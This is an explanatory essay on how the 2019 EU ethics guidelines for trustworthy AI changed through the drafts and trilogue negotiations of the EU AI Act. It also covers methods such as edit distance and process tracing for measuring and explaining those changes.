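# How trustworthy-AI principles changed on their way into the EU AI Act

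## The principles, the institutions and the chain of drafts

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI in nearly every sector and grades its rules by risk. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha 2025) divides them into five tiers. At the top are practices that the Act bans. Next are high-risk systems, which must meet technical requirements. They either belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, or serve a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or policing. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own duties. For some other systems, the only duty is to tell people certain things, for instance that they are talking to a machine. All remaining systems have no new duties. The Act puts most duties on the provider, who develops a system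 or places it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it under its own authority.

In 2018 the EU had no such law, and the European Commission was resisting calls for one. It appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI instead: 52 people, about half from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which companies could follow or ignore as they pleased. Two years later the Commission proposed a binding law that borrowed from them. How much of the guidelines came through, and in what form, is largely a question about wording, and the wording of an EU law passes through many hands. (Smuha was the expert group's coordinator and has since become a critic of the Act, which is worth remembering where the chapter judges the law's protections rather than tells its history.)

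### What the guidelines ask for

Under the guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with existing law, ethical AI respects values that the law may not cover, and robust AI works reliably, since a well-meant system can still do damage if it fails. The ethical part rests on four principles. Respect for human autonomy means that people dealing with AI keep control over their own decisions. Prevention of harm and fairness have roughly their usual meanings, though fairness here includes being able to contest a decision. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

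Four principles are still too abstract to build anything from, so the group turned them into seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official web page for the document, summarises them in this order:

1. Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and humans should be able to oversee it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: systems should resist attack, have a fallback plan, and be accurate, reliable and reproducible.
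3. Privacy and data governance: beyond data protection, this covers the quality and integrity of data and who may have access to it.
4. Transparency: systems should be traceable, their decisions explainable to the person concerned, and people should know when they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible regardless of disability and involve the people with a stake in them.
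6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, including future generations, and take account of the environment and other living beings.
7. Accountability: auditors should be able to assess algorithms, data and design, and people should have access to redress.

Nearly every item on this list describes what AI "should" be, and hardly any specifies who must do what, by when, or what happens if they don't. That was deliberate. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) addressed everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, from companies to individuals, and left the details to context, on the grounds that a system recommending songs does not raise the same worries as one recommending a critical medical treatment. A statute has to specify whom it binds, when its duties apply and what the penalties are, and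 each of these choices can narrow, broaden or otherwise change the value it is meant to put into law.

### Who writes an EU law

Three institutions make most EU legislation. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal, and with few exceptions nobody else can start the process. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the national governments sit, can then both amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both approve the same text. (The Council is easy to confuse with the European Council, where heads of state or government meet, and with the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body at all.)

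Both institutions negotiate through representatives. In the Council, a different member state takes the Presidency every six months and negotiates for all of them. Spain held it in the second half of 2023, when most of the talks on the Act took place. The Presidency takes its instructions from the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee. In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties handled the Act jointly. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, prepared the committees' report.

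The formal procedure has Parliament and the Council send a bill back and forth in readings, but they usually settle it beforehand in trilogues, informal closed meetings of their negotiators and the Commission's. Parliament and the Council each arrive with a mandate, their own amended version of the whole bill. A note of 24 November 2023 from the Presidency to the ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), shows how the negotiators kept track of the texts in a table called the four-column document. Each row sets the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's wording side by side, with the draft agreement in the fourth column. Green rows were ready for confirmation and red ones needed a political decision. Many green rows also carry a label giving the origin of the wording, such as "EP Mandate".

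The table lets a reader trace changes in wording through the negotiations, but it does not explain why the parties made concessions. For example, the row on the Act's purpose shows that Parliament wanted the law to open by promoting human-centric and trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Presidency's counter-draft put the functioning of the internal market first and replaced the environment with "sustainability". The adopted Act still puts the internal market first, but it restores the reference to the environment as "environmental protection".

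The negotiating mandates also changed. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, but the ambassadors revised it on 14 July, 19 September and 20 October 2023, and the Presidency wrote the November note to get a further revision before the last trilogue. Anyone who compares the final Act with the 2022 text alone will therefore miss when the Council shifted, and may credit the final meeting with concessions that the member states had already authorised. The note also gives only one side's account. It is marked LIMITE, the Council's label for documents with restricted distribution, and in it the Presidency makes its case to governments whose consent it needed. The note is good evidence of what the Presidency was ready to offer, but weaker evidence of what Parliament would have accepted.

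Once the negotiators had a deal, the public stages could change very little. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on Parliament's vote, the Council had promised in a letter of 2 February 2024 to approve Parliament's position if it matched the agreed text. The two committees then tabled the entire compromise as amendment 808, the only amendment tabled. Parliament's position of March 2024 replaced the amendments it had adopted in June 2023, and the Council approved the new position. Apart from changes made in a final check by lawyers and linguists, the differences between the text Parliament adopted in an open vote in 2023 and the finished law come from meetings closed to the public.

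### Articles and recitals

An EU regulation has two main parts. The numbered articles, together with any annexes they refer to, are legally binding and create duties, rights and powers. The preamble before them consists of numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles and help readers interpret them. Articles usually use the verb "shall", while recitals use "should". An authority can fine a company for breaking an article of the AI Act, but not for ignoring a recital.

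When an article is vague, a court or regulator will look to the recitals for its meaning, so negotiators fight over them. But a recital can only shape the meaning of a duty that an article already contains.

The Act's preamble cites the expert group's guidelines by name. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should "take into account" the guidelines, among other documents. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements but describes them as "non-binding ethical principles", distinct from the "legally binding requirements of this Regulation" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). It therefore doesn't oblige companies to provide "societal and environmental well-being", for example. Whether one of the Act's articles creates such an obligation varies among the seven requirements.

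### The texts in order

The table below lists the documents and meetings that matter for a comparison. The dates of the first four trilogues come from the Presidency's note of November 2023. The dates of the later steps in 2024 come from European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, and the signature and publication dates of both regulations come from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Date | Text or event | Content or result |
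|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2018 | Draft Ethics Guidelines | Consultation draft with two components, five principles and ten requirements |
| 8 April 2019 | Final Ethics Guidelines | Three components, four principles, seven requirements |
| February 2020 | White Paper on AI | Commission's outline of a law, with new duties for high-risk AI only |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | First full legal text |
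| 6 December 2022 | Council mandate | The member states' position, adopted unanimously |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament mandate; first trilogue | The three institutions state their priorities on the day of Parliament's vote |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue | Agreement on less disputed parts and on most support for innovation |
| 2 to 3 October 2023 | Third trilogue | More of the less disputed parts; no agreement on scope or on which uses are high-risk |
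| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue | Agreement on how to classify a system as high-risk |
| 6 to 8 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue | Political agreement on the whole Act |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's vote | 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | Council's approval | Same text as Parliament's |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature of Regulation 2024/1689 | Publication on 12 July, entry into force on 1 August |
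| 8 July 2026 | Signature of Regulation 2026/1744 | The "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amends the Act; publication on 24 July |

Some accounts, including European Sources Online, date the political agreement to 9 December 2023 because the last session ended late on the night of the 8th. The amending regulation passed much faster than the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and Council agreed on 7 May 2026, and the new rules entered into force on 27 July.

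In the trilogues, four political meetings over more than four months settled the easier chapters, and staff worked through much of the detail in technical meetings in between. Twelve topics were left for December, including the bans, the exceptions for police and national security, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and the general-purpose models. Many of the provisions that bear most directly on the guidelines' values were therefore still open at the last meeting, where negotiators could trade one item for another.

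Article numbers changed along the way as well. The rights assessment, for example, is Article 27 in the Act (draft Article 29a).

### Four ways a value can change

A value narrows in scope when it stays binding but covers fewer actors, uses or situations than before. For example, Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. In November 2023 the Presidency suggested limiting this duty to public bodies and to private companies that provide services of general interest. That would exempt a large share of private deployers.

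A principle can also keep its full breadth but lose its legal force when drafters move it to non-binding text. Parliament's mandate had an article of general principles for all AI systems (draft Article 4a), whereas the final Act puts the seven principles in a recital (recital 27).

Turning a value into a procedure is harder to judge. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid unfair bias. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases in their data. An outcome meant to benefit people becomes a task that a company performs and documents. Smuha objects that many of the Act's central provisions leave such tasks to the providers themselves, without adequate oversight or means of redress. However, an inspector can check whether a company examined its data, but can hardly check whether a system is fair in general.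 Some values may be enforceable only as procedures, so this kind of change is not necessarily a loss.

Finally, the legislators can write a value into the Act as a general requirement and leave a later body to decide what meets it. They do this mainly through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Until the standard exists, nobody knows exactly how much the requirement demands. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) give late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and so why the Act needed amending.

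These changes can overlap in a single provision, and none of them necessarily weakens a principle. Drafting adds content as well as removing it, and whether a provision has gained or lost depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The 2019 guidelines recommended a rights assessment but did not require one, and the Commission's proposal and the Council's mandate included no such duty. Even the Presidency's light version is stronger than the proposal, though it is weaker than Parliament's mandate. Compared with the guidelines, it is binding but applies to fewer people. Some additions have no counterpart in the 2024 Act. In 2026 the legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

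## Measuring what changed between drafts and testing who changed it

A careful reader can compare two versions of one article in a few minutes. But the AI Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes, most of which went through several versions, so comparing them all takes a program. Political scientists use text reuse analysis, in which a program finds the wording that one document shares with an earlier one and measures the rest. This can show that ten words entered a sentence between April 2021 and December 2022, but not whose pressure put them there or whether they would have gone in anyway. To investigate those questions, researchers use process tracing, which relies more on inference from evidence than on measurement.

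### From shared words to edit distance

A program starts by splitting each text into words, usually after removing punctuation and capital letters. Article 8(1) is a convenient example because it kept its number throughout and started out short. In the Commission's proposal it had twelve words: "High-risk AI systems shall comply with the requirements established in this Chapter." The Council mandate added ten more: "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art".

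The crudest way to compare drafts is to look for shared word sequences. Sliding a five-word window along each sentence gives eight sequences from the proposal and eighteen from the Council's version. All eight of the proposal's sequences also appear in the Council's, as one would expect when one drafter works from another's text. But the method is sensitive to small changes in wording. The adopted Act has "laid down in this Section" where the proposal had "established in this Chapter", and this change alone cuts the matches from eight to four, although the duty is the same.

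Local alignment finds the best-matching stretch anywhere in two documents, even if the wording differs slightly. The usual version, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, raises the score for every matching word, lowers it for every mismatch or gap, and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. A paragraph copied between two otherwise unrelated laws therefore still scores high.

For successive drafts of one text, researchers mostly use the minimum edit distance, the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the other. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, set it out as a recurrence, a rule that builds each result from earlier ones. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

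- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a word;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a word;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if word i of the old text equals word j of the new one, and 2 if it doesn't.

A substitution counts as two edits, one deletion and one insertion. At the edges of the grid one text is empty, so the distance is the number of words in the other. Suppose a drafter changes "shall comply" to "shall not comply". "Shall" matches "shall", so D(1, 1) = 0. Inserting "not" gives D(1, 2) = 1. Then "comply" matches "comply" with no further edits, so D(2, 3) = 1. By retracing the route with the fewest edits through the grid, the program can also list which words were added and deleted.

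The distance between the proposal and the Council mandate is 10 for Article 8(1). Researchers divide the distance by length to compare texts of different sizes. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives 10/22, or 0.45, while dividing by the combined length of both gives 0.29, so a normalised figure is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given. The table below applies the same count to the first sentence of Article 8(1) in every version.

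| Version | Words | Distance from proposal | Distance divided by longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Council mandate, December 2022 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Parliament mandate, June 2023 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft agreement, September 2023 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | 34 | 26 | 0.76 |

The Council did not lose its qualifier in September 2023, although these figures suggest that it did and that it won the qualifier back by November. In the four-column table of 25 September, circulated by the Council of the European Union, a new paragraph 1a appears directly below the unchanged sentence. It requires providers to take account of guidelines and of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", including as harmonised standards may reflect it. The paragraph contains seven of the Council's ten words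 in the same order, and local alignment across the whole article would find them. Those words came from Parliament's mandate, which also included the qualifier but put it in a separate paragraph.

In the November draft, the negotiators deleted paragraph 1a and put the phrase "state of the art" back into paragraph 1, together with a reference to the system's intended purpose. The wording in force, on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, specifies the state of the art "on AI and AI-related technologies". The page gives the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, and the 2026 amendment did not change the article. The qualifier spares providers demands that nobody can yet meet, but it also makes the requirements stricter as techniques improve.

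The intended purpose was not new either, since the proposal's paragraph 2 already required providers to take it into account, along with the risk management system of Article 9. The Act covers risk management in a second sentence of paragraph 1, and all twenty words of that sentence come from the proposal's paragraph 2. A program that compares the two texts paragraph by paragraph counts those words as new, while one that compares whole articles counts them as unchanged.

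### Text that drafters move

Ordinary edit distance treats a move as a rewrite. If drafters cut a 100-word paragraph and paste it two pages later, the algorithm counts 100 deletions and 100 insertions. Hermansson and Cross wrote a program called DocuToads that counts the move as one operation. It lays the old text along one side of a grid and the new text along the other, and numbers consecutive matching words 1, 2, 3 and so on. An unchanged passage appears as a diagonal run of rising numbers, and a moved passage appears as the same run shifted sideways. The program then searches for the route through the grid with the fewest edits. It ignores runs of fewer than about five words because phrases like "of the" occur throughout most texts.

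They tested DocuToads on 20 EU laws that Parliament and the Council had disputed all the way to the conciliation committee, the last stage of the legislative procedure. Two other political scientists, Franchino and Mariotto, had already coded 525 substantive amendments in these laws by hand. Pairing the three versions of each law (the Council's, Parliament's and the final one) gave 60 comparisons. The DocuToads distance accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the number of hand-coded amendments, and ordinary edit distance for 73 percent. Across 2,328 individual articles, the figures were 76 and 70 percent. Much of the difference came from a few laws with large moves of text. The ordinary algorithm counted 1,768 edits between the Council's and Parliament's versions of the 1998 act on Socrates, an education programme, while DocuToads counted 396.

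Hermansson and Cross also reread the 100 articles on which the program and the human coders disagreed most. In 39 of them, both had found the same change but assigned it to neighbouring articles. In 31, the coders had counted an amendment that changed very few words. In 15, the program had detected a substantive change that the coders had missed, so the hand count was not a fully reliable benchmark.

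The test shows that edit distance is a good measure of the amount of amending. It is a weaker guide to how much the amendments mattered, as a second test on 66 German bills shows. When Hermansson and Cross counted the articles with more than 25 edits, the count accounted for 87 percent of the variation in an earlier hand count of amended articles, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the cut-off that fitted best. The raw number of changed words accounted for only 26 percent.

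### The same idea in other words

All these methods need shared wording, so they can miss an idea that was copied in different words. To detect paraphrase, researchers use sentence embeddings. A neural network trained on large amounts of text turns each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the sentences are unrelated.

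This method works less well on legal prose, because so much of it sounds alike. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) sampled pairs of subsections with cosine scores of at least 0.85 from US congressional bills and had people label them. Of the 4,721 pairs left after they removed boilerplate, 2,417, or more than half, had no policy idea in common. They did much better by training language models on the human labels and on artificial examples. They also kept "identical" and "almost identical" as separate classes, since changing a single word can produce a different policy, as when a tax credit becomes a tax exemption.

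The most ambitious use of the technique on EU lawmaking is *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023), which compares about 49,000 position papers from some 2,500 interest groups with the speeches and amendments of members of Parliament from 2014 to 2019. An amendment is hard to match directly to a position paper because it consists of a few altered words in an article. Suresh and colleagues therefore gave a language model the old and new versions and had it write the sentence a lobbyist would use in a position paper to ask for that change. The model handled short edits well, including the change from "shall" to "should", but it produced invented content when whole articles were added or deleted. Suresh and colleagues dropped those cases, which left about 89,000 amendments.

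No list exists of who influenced whom, so the researchers checked their matches against retweets and published meetings between politicians and lobbies. Their best method scored an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning it ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about three times in four. They caution that a match doesn't prove influence, since a green politician and a wind-power association may simply agree. Their data also end before the AI Act existed. With similar caution, Pagliari and Young's *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups* used shared passages in comment letters on EU proposals to map which groups pass text to one another, and found that these networks differ from the formal lobbying coalitions.

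### Studies of EU laws, and the missing comparison

Several political scientists have used edit distance to measure changes across EU legislation as a whole. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, compared Commission proposals with the resulting laws. They found that the amount of change depends on the formal and informal setting of the negotiations and on features of the proposal, and that proposals settled in informal talks were amended more. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, re-examined this question using Christian Rauh's dataset of all Commission proposals from 1983 to 2016. Rauh's measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the chance that any given word of the proposal changes.

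Laloux noticed that about 19 percent of the laws in the sample were "trivial agreements", which passed almost unaltered because no one objected to them. Earlier studies had grouped these with either the informal or the formal cases, which skewed the averages. After separating them, Laloux found that trilogues probably made no difference to how much of a proposal survived. Both sides had counted words by similar methods but disagreed because they sorted the laws differently.

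Nobody appears to have published a word-level comparison of the 2019 guidelines, the drafts and the adopted AI Act. In a related study, *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched more than 500 EU documents from 2018 to April 2025 for phrases such as "trustworthy AI" and "fair AI". "Trustworthy AI" occurs in 149 of them, with a peak in 2021. Only about 15 to 20 percent of its appearances are in documents they class as binding, and that class includes proposals for directives and legislative resolutions, which are not yet binding. Counting phrases also misses rules that don't use them. "Fair AI" fades from the documents after 2022, but the rules on biased data stayed in Article 10, which never uses that phrase.

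Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, analysed 436 ethics charters quantitatively and argues that the expert group's work influenced the Act, but the quantitative analysis covers only the charters, not the drafts. Harrison, in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, sorted passages from the guidelines and other EU papers into categories by hand. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) uses sentence similarity on the Act itself, but compares it with theories of ethics.

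The gap makes sense because, as Hermansson and Cross warn, edit distance suits texts that drafters revise, not texts that they write afresh. The Commission wrote its proposal as a new document in a different genre rather than editing the guidelines, so a high distance between the two would show only that a statute doesn't read like an ethics paper. Embeddings could propose matching passages, but judging by the American bills, a reader would have to throw out many of them. Edit distance is therefore useful for drafts from April 2021 onwards, but there is little substitute for reading when comparing the guidelines with the proposal.

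### Where the counts mislead

An edit's size and its importance differ most when the edit involves negations or numbers. Inserting "not" after "shall" in Article 8(1) would abolish the duty with a distance of only 1, compared with 10 for the Council's mild qualifier. An amendment that reads "Article 4 is deleted" shares almost no words with the text it removes, so a program that matches amendments to final laws will tend not to detect that it was adopted.

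Text can change in legal force when it moves, even if every word stays the same. The seven words about the state of the art were already in Article 9(3) of the Commission's proposal, where they applied only to the measures a provider takes against risks. The adopted Act moves them to Article 8(1), where they qualify all the technical requirements for high-risk systems, from data quality to human oversight. DocuToads would count this as a minor edit, although it matters much more than that to a provider. The program would also record a single move if drafters shifted a sentence word for word from an article to a recital, where it would not be binding.

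Copying text out of the negotiating tables can introduce errors before the counting begins. The tables mark additions in bold italics and deletions with strikethrough, and text copied from a PDF usually keeps the words but loses the strikethrough. The copied text has "usersdeployers", for example, where Parliament had replaced "users" with "deployers". A more serious error affects Article 9(2)(b), on estimating the risks of foreseeable misuse. The negotiators had struck it out in the September 2023 draft, but the copied text still contains the entire point, with the word "deleted" stuck to its end. The point was back by November, and it is in the Act. A program comparing the copied text would rate the two drafts almost identical, even though one of them had deleted the provision. The proposal's old Article 8(2) also appears undeleted in the copied November table, though its content had already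 moved up into paragraph 1. Anyone who computes distances from these files has to check them against the page images first.

### How to read a four-column document

The rows of the four-column document are numbered, and rows that one institution inserted have a letter after the number, so row 102a falls between rows 102 and 103. In November 2023 the document had a fifth column containing Presidency proposals that Parliament had not accepted. An empty cell in Parliament's or the Council's column usually means that the institution had proposed nothing for that row.

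Besides green and red, the September 2023 note uses yellow for rows that staff had provisionally agreed and Parliament still had to check. Square brackets mark words in a row that were still open. None of these colours is final. Row 222a was yellow in September and repeated a paragraph from Parliament's mandate nearly word for word. Under that paragraph, a product that already met equivalent requirements in EU safety law would have counted as meeting the AI Act's too. In the November draft the row was green, but it now made providers responsible for meeting all the applicable requirements and let them merge the testing and paperwork with what the safety laws already require. This became Article 8(2) of the Act.

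The label under that green cell is "Text Origin: EP Mandate", but the new paragraph drops what Parliament had asked for. Other labels are also unreliable. In the September table, row 229a limits a provider's risk management to risks that design or information can reduce. It repeats the Council's wording exactly, but its label is "Auxiliary 1", which the note does not explain. The November label on Article 8(1) is "Council Mandate", though part of the sentence comes from the Commission's second paragraph. The label seems to record which version the staff started from for each cell, and they did not always update it after they rewrote the text.

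Even a correct label identifies only the text from which somebody copied. The wording about the state of the art in Article 8 is the Council's, but the Council's demand may have made no difference. Parliament's paragraph 1a and the Commission's Article 9 contained the same phrase, so the Act would quite possibly have ended up with a similar qualifier anyway. A government may also press for a change and let the Presidency or the Commission's staff find the words, so that its influence leaves no trace in its own column. Institutions also put demands into a mandate in order to trade them away later, so a column records a bargaining position as much as a preference.

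Access to the negotiating documents has improved somewhat since the talks. *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024), an alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that an 892-page table comparing the mandates was leaked on 22 January 2024, followed by a 258-page consolidated text. But each table records the negotiations at a single moment, so readers can see what changed between two tables but not how it changed.

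### Testing a cause

Process tracing is a method for investigating what caused a particular outcome. The investigator lists rival explanations and works out what evidence each would have left in the record before looking for it. The legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto has applied the method to the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

Some evidence almost has to exist if an explanation is true. Political scientists call looking for it a hoop test. Failing to find it seriously weakens the explanation, but finding it proves little, because rival explanations may predict it too. Other evidence, called a smoking gun, is nearly conclusive because one would hardly ever find it unless the explanation were true. An example is a memo in which a negotiator admits to trading one article for another. The absence of such a memo means much less, since negotiators seldom write such things down.

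Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Start with a prior, the probability one gives the explanation before seeing the evidence. Then estimate two likelihoods: how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, and how probable if it is false. The updated probability, or posterior, is

prior × likelihood if true ÷ (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false).

With a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, the posterior probability is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. The next table compares the two kinds of test using the same prior and illustrative likelihoods.

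| Kind of evidence | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Posterior if found | Posterior if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary (hoop test) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Nearly conclusive (smoking gun) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The likelihoods are judgements, so nobody can look them up. Writing them down lets a critic dispute a particular number instead of the general impression.

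### Democracy and the rule of law in Article 1

The Commission's proposal had no article stating the regulation's purpose. Article 1 began with a list of what the regulation lays down, and the Council mandate did not change that. Article 1(1) of the adopted Act states a purpose and includes democracy and the rule of law among the fundamental rights that the Act protects.

The obvious explanation is that Parliament demanded the references to democracy and the rule of law and the Council gave way. The member states might also have added them anyway. Article 2 of the EU treaty lists both among the Union's values, the expert group's guidelines had a passage on respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law, and the Council of Europe was negotiating an AI convention with both terms in its title. Or the Spanish Presidency may have wanted the words itself and presented them as a concession to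 Parliament.

If Parliament was the cause, it must have demanded the words before they entered the joint draft. It did so in its mandate of June 2023, and the Commission's and Council's cells in that row are empty, so the explanation passes the hoop test. It seems less likely that the member states would have added the words on their own, because they had some twenty months to do so before they unanimously adopted a mandate without them.

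The strongest evidence is the note of 25 September 2023, in which the Presidency of the Council of the European Union told the ambassadors that it wanted to explore whether the Council could "move towards the EP's position". It asked whether governments would be "flexible" enough to accept new wording at the start of Article 1 with references to democracy and the rule of law. Such a request would be expected if Parliament's demand was what mattered, so a likelihood of 0.9 seems fair. If the governments had wanted the words anyway, the Presidency would have had little reason to ask for flexibility, though it might have done so out of routine or to make the package look more generous, so the likelihood here is set at 0.2. With an even prior, these estimates give a probability of 0.82 that Parliament's demand was the cause. A sceptic who puts the second likelihood at 0.5 gets 0.64.

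The note is much weaker evidence against the idea that the Presidency wanted the words for its own reasons, since a Presidency that did would have written the same request. The attached draft is slight evidence against that idea. Parliament had listed democracy and the rule of law separately from fundamental rights, but the Presidency's version included them in "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter", which looks more like a reluctant concession than something the Presidency wanted. The delegations discussed the matter at the working party meeting of 20 September, but the note doesn't reproduce their comments, which would be needed to settle the question.

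Talks on the Act's subject matter and scope broke down at the October trilogue. The November note nevertheless contains the same purpose clause, except that "to promote" has become "promoting". The row is still red, but none of the six questions that the Presidency put to the ambassadors in that note concerns it. Most likely the governments had already accepted the wording and it was on hold until the larger bargain was reached. Applying Bayes' rule again to this note would be double counting, because the same office wrote both notes for the same audience and repeated itself. With the same likelihoods, it would raise the probability to 0.95. Official notes also contain mistakes. The November note dates one revision of the Council's mandate to 19 September, six days before the Presidency sent the request for it. The September note gives the ambassadors' meeting as 29 September, which is almost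 certainly the right date for the revision.

Parliament very probably caused the words to appear, but the Presidency may have found them easy to concede, because a purpose clause guides interpretation and imposes no duty on a provider. The Presidency raised them in the same question as the national security exemption, which the governments cared about far more.

Parliament had also wanted Article 9(2) to require providers of high-risk systems to identify risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The September draft kept this requirement in square brackets. The November draft kept only health, safety and fundamental rights, and the adopted Article 9 lists the same three. The 2026 amending regulation did not change the purpose clause. Its only change to Article 1 was to add "small mid-cap enterprises" to the final item on the list, on support for innovation.

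## What the expert group settled and what it left out

Before the values reached the Commission's 2021 proposal, the expert group argued over them for nine months. It published a draft in December 2018 and a final version in April 2019, and left out some things its members had fought for. The two versions are the best check on what members later said about one another.

### Fifty-two members and nine months

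The Commission published its call for experts in March 2018, and the group first met on 28 June. Its mandate covered two documents: ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU and its member states. Neither would be binding, because Commission expert groups only advise. According to the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, members criticised the timetable, which gave them six months for a first draft and three more for the final text. A smaller Commission group on digital technology and labour markets, with nine members, also had nine months.

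The group's members came from 28 countries, and 44 percent of them were women. The balance between sectors was more contentious. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including industry associations, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP was represented by an employee, a trade association, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

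Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did. Smuha sees the consensus rule as a safeguard, because no camp could impose its views on the others. But the rule also makes it hard to adopt a prohibition that half the members dislike. Members who signed did not necessarily agree with every statement, according to a notice on the first page.

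The December draft was open for comment for six weeks and drew more than 500 responses. Representatives of the member states gave theirs at a meeting on 22 January 2019. Some readers found the draft too pessimistic about AI, and others found it too optimistic. After January the group met three more times, the last on 18 and 19 March.

### The dispute over "red lines"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines"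 from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, who was also a member, supported his account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The December draft partly supports this. In a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence discussed the four items on Metzinger's list: identification without consent, covert AI systems, mass citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. The group had kept the topics but dropped the prohibition. But the heading already used the word "concerns", so any change to that label happened before a draft was made public. According to a note in the section, the members had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns.

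Metzinger (2019) criticised the guidelines before the final version came out. In slides for an event on 19 March, the last day of the group's last meeting, he wrote "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". The words "any more" imply that an earlier version had non-negotiable red lines.

The group did remove one real prohibition after December, though it was not in the section on concerns. The draft's passage on citizens' rights includes the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government," which is missing from the matching passage in the final guidelines. Neither text shows who wanted it removed. Because it restricted governments and not companies, governments had a reason to object as well as industry, and they had been consulted in January.

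The group also moved the concerns from the first chapter, where they followed directly from the ethical principles, to the end of the document, next to a list of AI's opportunities. But the final passage on scoring is stricter than the draft in one respect. It covers large-scale scoring by private actors as well as public authorities, and asks for a clear justification for any scoring. Both versions support the European Parliament's 2018 resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on autonomous weapons.

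Metzinger also said that the final document had no non-negotiable principles left, which is wrong if taken literally. The April text describes some fundamental rights as absolute, with human dignity as the example, and says that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system "should not proceed in that form". But it names no use of AI that always falls under this rule, so developers have to recognise such cases themselves, whereas a red line would have ruled out specific uses in advance.

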